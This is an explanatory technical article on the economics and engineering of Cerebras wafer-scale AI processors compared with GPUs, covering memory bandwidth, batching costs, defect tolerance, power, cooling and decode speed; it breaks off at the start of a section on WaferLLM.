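# Wafer-scale AI processors and the cost of training and serving large models compared with GPUs

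## What training and serving a large model costs, and why memory matters

A wafer-scale processor is a single chip that covers most of a silicon wafer, the 300 mm disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. Cerebras Systems, a California company founded in 2015, is the main seller. Its current processor, the WSE-3, has 44 GB of memory on the wafer itself and can read it at 21 petabytes (21 million gigabytes) per second. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that runs most AI, has several times as much memory but reads it thousands of times more slowly. Cerebras's machines can therefore generate text for each user much faster than GPUs usually do. Whether they also make AI cheaper depends on how a large language model uses memory during training and when answering.

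Training produces a model, and serving, or inference, runs it for users. Both cost the largest companies billions of dollars a year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion in 2025 on computing for training and research and about $2.7 billion on computing for serving. By October 2026 the company had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Ma and Patterson (2026), of Google, write in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the cost of serving decides whether the business is viable.

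### One request, step by step

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that are learned in training and stay fixed while the model serves users. Meta's openly released Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 GB at two bytes each. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

When a user sends Llama 3 70B a document of about 4,000 tokens to summarize, the model first reads the whole prompt in parallel, a phase called prefill. The processor fetches each weight from memory and applies it to all 4,000 tokens, which takes about two FLOPs (one multiplication and one addition) per weight per token, or about 560 trillion FLOPs in total. Nvidia's B200 GPU, which has a peak rate of 2,250 trillion FLOPs a second on 16-bit numbers, would need at least a quarter of a second to do this arithmetic. It can read the weights in only 17.5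 milliseconds, so arithmetic limits the speed of prefill.

During prefill, each layer of the model computes a "key" and a "value" for every token. These are two lists of numbers used to process later tokens, and the processor stores them in the KV cache to avoid computing them again. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that the cache for Llama 3 70B takes 1.3 GB at a context of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at 128,000.

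In the next stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the processor cannot handle them in parallel as it does in prefill. For every new token, it must apply all the weights again and read the whole KV cache. A GPU has too little memory inside the processor to hold the weights between tokens, so it fetches all 140 GB each time. On the B200, which has a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, this takes 17.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.06 milliseconds. The GPU's arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and the user gets at most 57 tokens per second, regardless of the chip's peak FLOPS.

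Published prices reflect the difference between the phases. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, notes in a blackboard lecture (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Reiner Pope*) that model companies have tended to charge three to five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens. He infers from this that memory bandwidth limits decode to a large degree. Decode's share of the work is also growing. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) finds that reasoning models spend a larger fraction of their time in decode because they write long chains of intermediate text before they answer.

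Many recent models reduce the problem by using only some of their weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer holds many blocks of weights ("experts"), and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has about 700 billion weights, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token. Decoding for a single user then requires reading only the active weights.

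### Sharing the reading

Serving many users at once keeps arithmetic units from sitting idle. A server groups requests into a batch, reads each weight from memory once per step, and uses it for every request in the batch. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this to one trip to a warehouse that fills many orders. Requests can't share reads of the KV cache in this way, because each user's conversation has its own cache and the processor must read every cache at every step.

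Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches to get the same benefit, since different users' tokens call on different experts. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for how much of the model a batch touches. If each token uses one-sixteenth of the experts and the choices are random, a single request reads about 6% of the expert weights, 16 requests together read 64%, and 64 requests read 98%. Pope's rule of thumb in the Dwarkesh Podcast lecture is that on most GPUs the reading and the arithmetic balance at a batch of about 300 times the ratio of total to active weights, leaving the KV cache aside. With DeepSeek-V3's weight counts the rule gives more than 5,000 simultaneous requests. (Pope himself uses a rougher ratio and arrives at two to three thousand.)

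Engineers put all this in terms of arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOPs done for each byte moved to or from memory. The roofline rule then sets a ceiling on what a processor can do:

attainable FLOPS = min(peak FLOPS, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Decoding for one user of Llama 3 70B takes two FLOPs for each two-byte weight, an arithmetic intensity of 1 FLOP per byte. At that intensity, the B200's memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second limits it to 8 trillion FLOPS, about 0.4% of its peak of 2,250 trillion. Reaching the peak requires an intensity of about 281 FLOPs per byte (2,250 ÷ 8). Work above that intensity is compute-bound, while work below it is memory-bound, and faster arithmetic would not speed it up.

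Real servers usually operate well below the meeting point during decode. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) gives an example for Nvidia's H20 GPU, where the limits meet at 74 FLOPs per byte. Decode with a batch of 64 performed only about 11 FLOPs per byte, so even at 80% of its memory bandwidth, the GPU could use just 12% of its arithmetic capacity. Better software can close that gap only by raising the ratio of FLOPs to bytes.

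### Two kinds of memory

Chip designers can ease the bottleneck with either of two kinds of memory. SRAM sits inside the processor, next to the arithmetic units, and is very fast, but it takes up a lot of expensive silicon because each bit usually needs six transistors. HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips placed beside the processor. DRAM needs only one transistor and a capacitor per bit, which makes it far denser and cheaper, but every byte has to travel between chips.

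GPUs keep the weights and the KV cache in HBM and typically have only hundreds of megabytes of SRAM. The WSE-3 keeps both in SRAM, which takes up half the wafer's silicon, according to Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The table compares their WSE-3 figures with Patel and Singh's B200 figures. Dividing these figures gives the third and fifth rows.

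| | WSE-3 (SRAM) | B200 GPU (HBM) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 44 GB | 192 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 21,000 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Time to read the whole memory once | 0.002 milliseconds | 24 milliseconds |
| Peak arithmetic, 16-bit | 15.6 PFLOPS | 2.25 PFLOPS |
| Intensity at which the limits meet | 0.74 FLOPs per byte | 281 FLOPs per byte |

A PFLOPS is a thousand trillion FLOPs per second. Cerebras advertises 125 PFLOPS, but that number assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight operations. In theory, the wafer can keep its arithmetic units busy even with one user, which a GPU cannot do. The columns are not matched on price, since a wafer costs far more than a GPU. Xie and colleagues think one wafer should be compared with about $1 million of other hardware, or 16 GPUs. Sixteen B200s hold about 3,000 GB of memory.

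SRAM's weakness is its limited capacity. Llama 3 70B at 16 bits does not fit on one WSE-3, and today's largest models are many times bigger. Ma and Patterson consider this a decisive reason not to rely on SRAM alone. They argue that the idea was plausible when Cerebras and Groq, another maker of SRAM-based chips, began about a decade ago, but that language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory and both companies had to add external DRAM. This shows that a large model needs many wafers, but not how much customers will pay for the speed.

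According to Ma and Patterson, the price of HBM per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025 because taller stacks are harder to make, while ordinary DRAM fell to about half its 2022 price over a similar period. All memory prices then jumped in 2026. Memory bandwidth has also long grown more slowly than computing speed. Between 2012 and 2022, the peak 64-bit FLOPS of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold.

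### Cost per token

The cost of serving comes down to one division:

cost per token = hourly cost of the machine ÷ tokens produced per hour

The hourly cost is either the rental price or, for an owner, the purchase price spread over the machine's life plus electricity, cooling and space. Throughput, the number of tokens produced per hour, equals the batch size times the speed per user. An operator can raise throughput by enlarging the batch, but the machine must then read another KV cache at each step for every added user, which slows generation for everyone.

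A B200 serving Llama 3 70B illustrates the trade-off. After the weights are loaded, 52 GB of its HBM remain, enough for the KV caches of 40 users with 4,000 tokens each if nothing else uses the space. The prices below assume a rent of $2 an hour, which is Erdil's figure for the older H100 GPU. A B200 may well rent for more, which would raise both prices in the same proportion.

| | 1 user | 40 users |
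|---|---|---|
| Bytes read per step | 141 GB | 192 GB |
| Time per step | 17.7 milliseconds | 24 milliseconds |
| Speed per user | 57 tokens/s | 42 tokens/s |
| Throughput | 57 tokens/s | 1,670 tokens/s |
| Cost per million output tokens | $9.80 | $0.33 |

Batching cuts the cost by a factor of about 30, while each user loses about a quarter of the speed. Pope says the gain from batching can reach a thousandfold. Here it stops at 30 because the memory is full, which is one reason operators pool the HBM of many GPUs. Even with unlimited memory capacity, the cost could not fall below about nine cents, because each user's 1.3 GB cache must be read separately, which takes 0.16 milliseconds per token.

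Increasing the speed for each user soon gets expensive. In the Dwarkesh Podcast lecture, Pope says that GPU servers commonly take around 20 milliseconds per step, or about 50 tokens per second for each user. This has held across GPU generations because operators fill the HBM with weights and caches, and reading all of it once takes roughly that long. To go much faster on the same GPUs, an operator has to leave part of the memory empty and so serve fewer people for the same hardware cost.

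Splitting the model over more GPUs speeds it up to a point, because each GPU reads a smaller share of the weights. But the GPUs must exchange results several times in every layer, and these exchanges take longer as more GPUs are added. Erdil estimates that on H100s, a setup that balances speed against price for Llama 3.1 405B, a larger Meta model, uses 8 GPUs and delivers 61 tokens per second to each user at $1.31 per million tokens. The fastest possible setup uses 48 GPUs, serves a single request at a time, and reaches only 122 tokens per second. Newer GPUs have changed these numbers, but the trade-off between speed and price remains, which explains why some companies sell a "fast mode" of the same model at several times the normal price.

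### What training costs

Training passes huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The usual estimate is that this takes 6 × N × D FLOPs, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Running the model forward takes two FLOPs per weight per token, and working out how each weight should change takes four more. For Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, that gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. If an H100 sustains 40% of its peak of 990 trillion FLOPs per second, the run takes about 4.4 million GPU-hours, or roughly $9 million at $2 an hour.

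Training uses hardware in much the same way as prefill. The text already exists, so the processor can work on thousands of tokens at once and use each weight it reads in many calculations. The main limits on training speed are arithmetic and the network that connects the thousands of chips in a training cluster.

Epoch AI found that the cost of the final training run, counting hardware depreciation and energy, grew 2.4-fold a year across 45 models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that, before that run, companies also spend heavily on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Their colleagues at Epoch AI had estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs of models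 it released. Generating synthetic data is decode, so faster or cheaper serving could also lower part of these research costs.

### Three separate questions

Talk of wafers making AI cheaper tends to merge three questions that can have different answers.

At ordinary speeds, in the tens of tokens per second, a GPU can run a large batch, so each read of the weights already serves many users. To make tokens cheaper at those speeds, a wafer has to deliver more throughput per dollar than a GPU, and its small memory makes that harder.

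Wafers may make it affordable to serve each user hundreds or thousands of tokens per second. A GPU can approach such speeds only by shrinking its batch, which raises its cost per token. A wafer could therefore cost much more per token than a GPU at 40 tokens per second per user and still be cheaper at 1,000.

In training, wafer-scale processors lose most of the advantage they get from memory bandwidth. Whether they make training cheaper depends on how much arithmetic a dollar buys, how much of that arithmetic the machine can sustain, and how well many machines work together on one model.

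## How a whole wafer is made to work as one processor

Factories make many chips on one wafer and then saw them apart because the machines that print circuits can pattern only a small area at a time, and because every wafer has defects that would ruin a very large chip of ordinary design. Cerebras had to solve both problems and also power and cool a piece of silicon 57 times the size of Nvidia's H100.

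### Why chips are small

A lithography machine prints a circuit by shining light onto the wafer through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern. It exposes one rectangular field, moves the wafer along and exposes the next. A single exposure covers at most 858 mm², according to Xie and colleagues, and this sets the maximum size of an ordinary chip. The H100 comes close at 814 mm². Narrow lanes called scribe lines run between the fields, and a saw cuts along them.

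Defects would make very large chips impractical even if a machine could print them in one go. A stray particle or a misprinted line can break a circuit, and a bigger chip is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, the share of chips with no defect at all is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. In Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025), the company puts D at about 0.1 per cm² for the 5 nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes the WSE-3. At that density, 90% of 1 cm² chips are perfect. An 8 cm² chip, about the size of an H100, has 0.8 defects on average, and 45% are perfect. The WSE-3 covers 462 cm² and would have about 46 defects. The chance of a perfect one is around one in 10²⁰, so in practice no factory would ever make one.

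Nvidia can sell some H100s that have defects. The chip has 144 cores, and Nvidia sells it with 132 of them switched on, so up to 12 can be faulty. The commercial yield (the share of chips a company can sell) is therefore higher than the formula gives. A wafer-scale processor needs the same kind of tolerance on a much larger scale.

### Earlier attempts

Several companies tried to build wafer-scale products in the 1970s and 1980s, and all failed. Texas Instruments and ITT hoped to use the idea to get back into the market for complex processors, but neither released a product.

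The best-known attempt was Trilogy Systems, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl started in 1980 with about $230 million in financing. Trilogy wanted to build an IBM-compatible mainframe from chips 64 mm on a side, or about 40 cm². Each chip would have had less than a tenth of the WSE-3's area, but even at today's defect density, fewer than 2% of them would be free of defects. Floods delayed the company's factory and later ruined its clean room. Amdahl eventually concluded that the approach would need a yield of 99.99%, which he did not expect for 100 years, and used the remaining money to buy another computer maker. The British company Anamartic developed a memory product made of stacked wafers in 1989, but could not get enough wafers and closed in 1992.

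Cerebras has not reached Amdahl's yield either. It chose a design that can work with dozens of defects, which neural networks made easier. A mainframe processor contains many different circuits, each of which needs its own backup. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which can be spread over a huge number of identical cores, so any spare core can replace any defective one.

Cerebras released its first wafer, with 400,000 cores, in 2019. It released a second in 2021 and a third, the WSE-3, in 2024, and all three are the same size.

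### How the wafer tolerates defects

The WSE-3 is a square 215 mm on a side, about the largest square that a 300 mm wafer can hold. TSMC prints it as 84 identical fields in a 12 by 7 grid. According to Lal's *Cerebras WSE-3*, each field measures about 17 by 30 mm, well within the limit for a single exposure.

On an ordinary wafer, these fields would be separate chips. Factories normally keep the scribe lines between them free of circuits, apart from structures for testing the manufacturing process. Cerebras worked with TSMC to run wires across these lines and connect each field to its neighbors. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with NVIDIA GPU-Based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) reports that cores on opposite sides of a scribe line can exchange data at the same bandwidth as cores within one field. The signals travel only a short distance and stay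 on the silicon, so they also need much less power than signals between separate chips.

The wafer has about 970,000 cores, of which Cerebras uses 900,000. Each core is a small processor with its own arithmetic unit, router and SRAM (about 49 KB, or 44 GB divided by 900,000). *Cerebras Systems and the Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026) describes how the routers link each core to its four nearest neighbors, forming a grid across the whole wafer. Cerebras disables faulty cores, activates spares and reroutes data around the gaps, so the grid appears complete to software. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* traces this approach to memory manufacturers, who have long put spare cells in their chips.

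Small cores keep the damage from each defect small. A WSE-3 core takes up about 0.05 mm², against roughly 6 mm² for a core on the H100. Cerebras uses these sizes to compare one WSE-3 with the 72 H100-sized chips that fit on a wafer, assuming that each defect disables one core:

| | 72 H100-sized chips | One WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total chip area | 58,608 mm² | 46,225 mm² |
| Expected defects | 59 | 46 |
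| Area of one core | 6.2 mm² | 0.05 mm² |
| Area lost to defects | 361 mm² | 2.2 mm² |

The GPUs lose 164 times as much area to defects, but this ratio overstates the practical difference because both companies switch off far more cores than the expected number of defects requires. Cerebras uses 93% of its cores and Nvidia 92%. Cerebras needs many more spares than defects, probably because a replacement has to be close to the core it replaces, and nobody knows in advance where the defects will be.

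Cutting a square from a round wafer also wastes the edges. Excluding unused cores, Cerebras gets about 43,000 mm² of working silicon from a wafer. Nvidia would get about 54,000 mm² from the 72 H100s if it could sell every one, so Cerebras gets more only if fewer than about 80% of the GPUs are good enough to sell. That may well be true, since Xie and colleagues report that nearly all of Cerebras's wafers are usable, while chips close to the exposure limit in size typically have yields well below 50%. If those yields already count chips that work with some cores switched off, wafer-scale manufacturing wastes no more silicon than GPU manufacturing.

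Cerebras acknowledges two simplifications in its calculation. Up to half of a chip's area may hold parts other than cores, which need their own protection against defects, and a cluster of defects could overwhelm the spares in one place. Kundu and colleagues repeat the company's calculation without testing it independently.

According to Xie and colleagues, Cerebras also orders a new set of masks for each batch of wafers, a step that GPU makers do not need. The masks are for the upper layers of metal wiring, which sit above the transistors, and they route the wiring around faulty cores. One set can serve a whole batch because wafers from the same batch tend to resemble one another more than wafers from different batches. Random defects still differ from wafer to wafer, so the masks presumably deal with faults that a batch has in common and the adjustable routing deals with the rest. The extra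 masks add materially to the cost of each wafer.

### Getting 25 kilowatts in

The WSE-3 in a CS-3 uses about 25 kilowatts. The wafer runs at about one volt, so it needs a current of around 25,000 amperes.

An ordinary chip can take in its power from the edges. If a wafer did the same, current for the center would have to cross about 10 cm of thin wiring. If that path had a resistance of only four millionths of an ohm, a current of 25,000 amperes would make the voltage drop by 0.1 volts, a tenth of the supply, and turn 2.5 kilowatts into heat. Cores in the center would get a lower voltage than those at the edge and might not work reliably.

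Cerebras therefore delivers power at right angles to the wafer, over its whole surface. In the CS-3, 12 power supplies feed 12 circuit boards at 50 volts. Each board serves a row of seven power modules from the American company Vicor, for a total of 84, one for each field on the wafer. The system lowers the voltage from 50 volts to 12 and then, just behind the wafer, to about 1. Current rises as voltage falls, so the last conversion should happen as close to the silicon as possible. Each module supplies only about 300 watts, less than a single high-end GPU uses. Kundu and colleagues count more than 300 voltage regulators, several for each field, and note that this provides some backup if one fails.

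The wafer also has to stay connected to its circuit board as both heat up. Silicon expands by about 2.6 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, and a typical circuit board by about 15 millionths. If both warm by 50 degrees, the board grows about 0.13 mm more than the wafer over a width of 215 mm, which would break some of the connections. On a chip 30 mm wide, the difference is less than 0.02 mm, which the connections can absorb by bending slightly.

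Cerebras developed a flexible connector that sits between the wafer and the board and absorbs this movement. Fasteners clamp together the circuit board, connector, wafer and cold plate, stacked in that order. No existing packaging equipment could assemble such a stack, so Cerebras also built its own tools and machines.

### Getting the heat out

Almost all of the 25 kilowatts turns into heat, about 54 watts per square centimeter of wafer, which is not unusual. An H100 uses up to 700 watts. Some of that goes to its HBM, but its main chip is only about 8 square centimeters, so the chip probably produces more heat per square centimeter than the wafer does. The wafer is harder to cool mainly because it is so wide.

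Air-cooled GPU servers often spread heat with a vapor chamber, a flat sealed vessel in which a liquid evaporates over the chip, condenses elsewhere and flows back through a wick. According to Xie and colleagues, a chamber as wide as the wafer would dry out because the wick could not return the liquid fast enough. The CS-3 instead runs water through tiny channels in the back of a copper plate, whose polished front presses against the wafer. Copper and silicon expand by different amounts, so the design lets the two surfaces slide over each other without losing contact.

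The CS-3 needs about 100 liters of water a minute, or 4 liters per kilowatt. Data centers built around Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, plan for about 1.5 liters per kilowatt. The water warms by only about 3.6 °C at the CS-3's rate, compared with nearly 10 °C at the lower rate. The smaller rise helps keep the temperature even, but the higher flow requires larger pumps and pipes.

The water also has to be colder. At Cerebras's data center in Oklahoma City, a chiller plant cools water to 5 °C, and a heat exchanger warms it to about 21 °C before it reaches the machines. Nvidia's rack accepts water at up to 45 °C. Outside air can cool water to that temperature for much of the year, so operators of Nvidia's racks can often leave their chillers off, but a CS-3 site needs them.

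It is less clear how long this assembly will last. Kundu and colleagues conclude that Cerebras has solved the main engineering problems, at a high cost, but that the long-term reliability of its special materials and connections still needs study. The wafer heats and cools many times over its life, and a failure in the connector or cold plate could take an entire machine out of service. Spare cores help only with faults in the wafer. In a GPU server, one failed GPU is a smaller loss, although it can interrupt a job running on many others.

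### The CS-4

In August 2026 Cerebras announced the CS-4, which gets about twice the speed out of the same wafer. The company calls the faster version the WSE-3 Turbo. StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* describes the Turbo as newly developed, but lists the same 5 nm process, area, transistor count, core count and memory as the WSE-3. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, attribute the gain to a doubled clock speed, which more power and better cooling make possible.

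The clock speed sets how many steps each core takes per second, so doubling it doubles the rate of arithmetic, the memory bandwidth and the rate at which data can leave the wafer, but doesn't increase memory capacity.

| | CS-3 | CS-4 |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM per wafer | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per wafer | 21.6 PB/s | 43.2 PB/s |
| Peak arithmetic per wafer, 16-bit | 15.6 PFLOPS | 31 PFLOPS |
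| Off-wafer bandwidth per wafer | 150 GB/s | 300 GB/s |
| Shortest delay between wafers | 5 microseconds | 2 microseconds |
| Wafers per rack | 2 | 3 |
| Power per wafer | 23 kW | 42 to 45 kW |

The arithmetic figures exclude the skipped operations that Cerebras counts in its advertised 125 and 250 PFLOPS. The power figure for the CS-4 is a third of the 125 to 135 kilowatts that Xie, Shan and Chu give for the whole rack. For the CS-3 they use 23 kilowatts, compared with 25 in their colleagues' earlier analysis.

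By these numbers, the CS-4 does twice the work for 1.8 to 2 times the power, a gain in performance per watt of 2 to 10%. The real gain may be slightly smaller, because Cerebras moved the pumps and heat exchangers out of the rack, so the power they use no longer counts toward the system's total.

Basic circuit physics predicts such a small gain. The power a chip uses to switch its transistors is proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) reports that the CS-4 gets nearly twice the power at almost the same voltage. Doubling the clock at a fixed voltage doubles the switching power, so each operation takes as much energy as before. To save much energy, Cerebras would need a lower voltage or a newer manufacturing process.

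Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* advertises a far larger improvement of "up to 10x more throughput per watt than CS-3". The hardware alone cannot account for that, since bandwidth, arithmetic and power all roughly doubled. A tenfold gain could still arise under selected conditions, such as at a speed per user close to the CS-3's limit, where a CS-3 can serve very few people and a CS-4 can serve many more. New software or help from other machines could also contribute. None of this would make the wafer ten times as efficient in general.

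Most of the engineering in the CS-4 went into power and assembly. The final voltage converters sit about 0.5 mm from the wafer, compared with about 50 mm on a typical GPU board, and the current no longer passes through a circuit board on the last part of its path. Each wafer can draw on up to 30 power supplies at the front of the rack. At the back, each wafer has a removable "backpack" that holds its cooling, power conversion and network connections. Technicians can disconnect a backpack without draining the rack's water, and sensors cut its power if they detect a leak.

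Cerebras says the new unit has half as many components as the old one and takes hours to install instead of days. Xie, Shan and Chu expect the simpler assembly to offset the cost of the extra power and cooling, keeping the cost of parts per wafer about the same. If so, the CS-4's economic advantage comes mainly from doing more work with each expensive wafer and only slightly from using less electricity. StorageReview reported that shipments would begin in the third quarter of 2026.

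### The next wafer

Cerebras plans to introduce its fourth-generation wafer in 2027 with its next system, the CS-5, not with the CS-4 as the numbering suggests. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, the company called the new chip only "our next-generation WSE". The name "Nexus", which also appears in coverage of these plans, refers to the rack design that the CS-4 already uses and the CS-5 will share. Later in 2026, Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* still presented the WSE-3 Turbo as the company's largest chip.

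Cerebras has published speed targets for the CS-5 of up to 10,000 tokens per second for each user on smaller open models and up to 5,000 on the largest models. It did not include the new wafer's memory capacity or manufacturing process, which greatly affect cost because they determine how many wafers a large model needs and how much energy each token takes.

Cerebras plans to stack DRAM directly on the wafer in the CS-6, so that each system can hold more of a model, but it has not given a date. ServeTheHome, in *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), interprets this as a plan to reduce the SRAM on each wafer and use the space for more cores. In the WSE-3, power already comes in through one face and heat leaves through the other, so a layer of DRAM would have to let either power or heat through. DRAM also loses its data faster as it gets hotter, which makes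 cooling the stack harder still.

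## Why memory on the wafer speeds up token generation

The WSE-3 reads weights from SRAM so quickly that memory bandwidth no longer limits decode speed. But Cerebras's measured speeds are only a few percent of what the bandwidth would allow, because the cores must exchange results hundreds of times per token.

### The roofline of the WSE-3

Decoding for one user with 16-bit weights performs 1 FLOP per byte read from memory, more than the 0.74 the WSE-3 needs to reach its peak of 15.6 PFLOPS. At 1 FLOP per byte, the SRAM could supply data for 21 PFLOPS, which is more than the cores can perform.

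GPU designs are moving in the opposite direction. The B200 needs 281 FLOPs per byte to stay busy on 16-bit numbers, and Xie and colleagues find that the requirement is climbing past 1,000 as GPUs add faster arithmetic on 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit weight takes up only half a byte, which raises the intensity of decoding for one user to 4 FLOPs per byte, but that is still far too low to keep a GPU busy.

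A larger batch helps GPUs much more than it helps the wafer. With 16-bit weights, and ignoring KV caches, each request in the batch adds about 1 FLOP per byte. The table applies the roofline rule to one wafer and to 16 B200s, the number of GPUs that Xie and colleagues suggest comparing with a wafer.

| Requests in the batch | Ceiling for one WSE-3 | Ceiling for 16 B200s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6 PFLOPS | 0.13 PFLOPS |
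| 32 | 15.6 PFLOPS | 4.1 PFLOPS |
| 122 | 15.6 PFLOPS | 15.6 PFLOPS |
| 281 or more | 15.6 PFLOPS | 36 PFLOPS |

The GPUs overtake the wafer at about 122 requests. One request already reaches the wafer's ceiling, while extra requests raise the GPUs' ceiling 281-fold. These upper limits exclude the time the GPUs spend communicating with one another, and the wafer's 44 GB could not hold the KV caches of many long requests.

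### Why Cerebras advertises 125 PFLOPS

Cerebras's advertised peak of 125 PFLOPS counts multiplications by zero as if the wafer had done them, although it skips them because the result is always zero. The figure is based on seven of every eight weights being zero. For the WSE-2, according to Xie and colleagues, Cerebras assumed that the chip could skip nine operations in ten. Nvidia also publishes "sparse" figures, but they are based on skipping only half the operations.

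In most large language models nearly every weight is nonzero, so the wafer can skip almost none of the arithmetic, and the relevant peak speed is the "dense" figure of 15.6 PFLOPS. Mixture-of-experts models leave most of their weights unused for each token, but a GPU can skip the unused experts too.

The wafer does a lot of arithmetic for one chip, but not for its area of silicon. Its 15.6 PFLOPS on 16-bit numbers is about what seven B200s can do. Xie and colleagues prefer to compare it with GPUs' peak rates on 4-bit numbers, because most commercial serving is moving to that format. By their figures, the WSE-3 is no faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, while a single Nvidia B300 reaches 13.5 PFLOPS on 4-bit numbers and a newer Rubin GPU reaches 35.

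### A 70-billion-weight model on four wafers

Llama 3 70B takes up 140 GB at 16 bits, and Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras ran it on four WSE-3s. The wafers use pipeline parallelism, so each holds a quarter of the layers, about 35 GB, and every token passes through all four in turn.

At 21 petabytes per second, a wafer reads its 35 GB in 1.7 microseconds, so all four, reading one after another, take 6.7 microseconds. Bandwidth alone would allow about 150,000 tokens per second for one user. Adding wafers does not raise this limit, because only one works on the user's token at a time. The arithmetic takes slightly longer than the reading, about 9 microseconds per token, which lowers the limit to around 110,000 tokens per second.

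In October 2024, Cerebras announced a speed of 2,100 tokens per second for Llama 70B, or one token every 476 microseconds. The table compares that time per token with the minimum time for each part of the work. It assumes four transfers between wafers per token, including the return to the first wafer, at the CS-3's shortest delay of 5 microseconds each.

| | Time per token | Share of the measured time |
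|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 6.7 microseconds | 1.4% |
| Arithmetic at the dense peak | 9 microseconds | 1.9% |
| Delays between wafers | 20 microseconds | 4% |
| Measured total | 476 microseconds | 100% |

The wafer can read and calculate at the same time, so these parts account for at most 7% of the total. Even if the wafer could reach 125 PFLOPS on this model, generation would be less than 2% faster for each user.

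Cerebras said that a software release alone had tripled the speed, which also suggests that the memory had not been the limit before. The company did not say in the announcement whether it used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. A successful check yields several tokens for one reading of the weights, so if Cerebras used this method, each pass took longer than 476 microseconds and the wafer was even further from its theoretical limit.

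### Where the rest of the time goes

Each layer of the model multiplies the list of numbers representing the current token by several large weight matrices. The wafer divides each matrix among thousands of cores. A core can multiply its piece in about a microsecond or less, but this gives it only part of each answer. The cores then have to add their partial results and send the sums back out before the next multiplication can start.

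These exchanges take time because the wafer is so large. *MeshRT* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the WSE-3 as a grid of 762 by 1,172 cores, and its measurements imply about 1.1 billion clock cycles per second. At one core per cycle, a message would take about 1.8 microseconds to travel between opposite corners. In that time, the cores together could read most of the wafer's 44 GB of memory. *Wafer-Scale AI Compute* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a core takes about 1,000 times as long to fetch data from a distant core as from its own memory.

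According to the MeshRT paper, sending a message to many cores at once takes 100 to 1,000 cycles. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and each needs at least six exchanges for its matrix multiplications, attention and normalization steps. At 1,000 cycles each, 480 exchanges would take about 436 microseconds, nearly all the time that remained unexplained. At 100 cycles each, they would take about 44 microseconds. Communication could therefore account for the whole gap, but the range is too wide to prove that it does.

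The cores also have to wait for one another. They share no memory, and each runs on its own clock and starts work when data arrives, so one late result delays every core that needs it. Waiting for a decision from the host, the ordinary server that controls the wafer, takes even longer. A round trip takes about 7,000 cycles, or 6.4 microseconds, longer than the average time Cerebras needed for a layer of Llama 70B.

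Generating a single token rarely uses the wafer's full bandwidth. In MeshRT, He and colleagues assigned each layer of a model with 9 billion weights to a square of 256 by 256 cores, about 7% of the wafer. While a layer processes the token, only that layer's cores read weights, at a combined rate of about 1.5 petabytes per second. Spreading each layer over more cores would raise this rate but lengthen the paths between them.

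The same group measured this trade-off on the WSE-2, Cerebras's previous wafer, in *WaferLLM* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Llama 3 8B generated 2,700 tokens per second on a square of 420 by 420 cores, but 2,243 on one of 660 by 660. The larger square was 17% slower despite having about 2.5 times the memory bandwidth.

Cerebras's results for a larger model fit this explanation. In late 2024 Cerebras ran Llama 3.1 405B, also with 16-bit weights, at 969 tokens per second. The model has 5.8 times as many weights as the 70B version, so it would have been 5.8 times slower if bandwidth set the speed, but it was only 2.2 times slower. The larger model has about 1.6 times as many layers, and so about 1.6 times as many rounds of communication, plus more transfers between wafers.

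The evidence on those transfers is mixed. Xie and colleagues stress that each added wafer brings a fixed delay of at least 5 microseconds, so a model on 20 wafers would lose at least 100 microseconds per token. But in MeshRT, He and colleagues report that transfers add less than 1% to the time per token. For a model they ran on four wafers at 2,770 tokens per second, this would be less than 4 microseconds, which is hard to reconcile with that minimum delay. He and colleagues may have counted only the time spent sending the data.

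If communication limits the speed of token generation, the CS-4's doubled clock should still nearly double the speed for each user, because it halves the time for every step across the wafer.

### WaferLLM

WaferLLM was the first published system for running large language models on a wafer. Congjie He and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh and Microsoft Research designed it to keep messages short and spread work evenly over the WSE-2's 850,000 cores.

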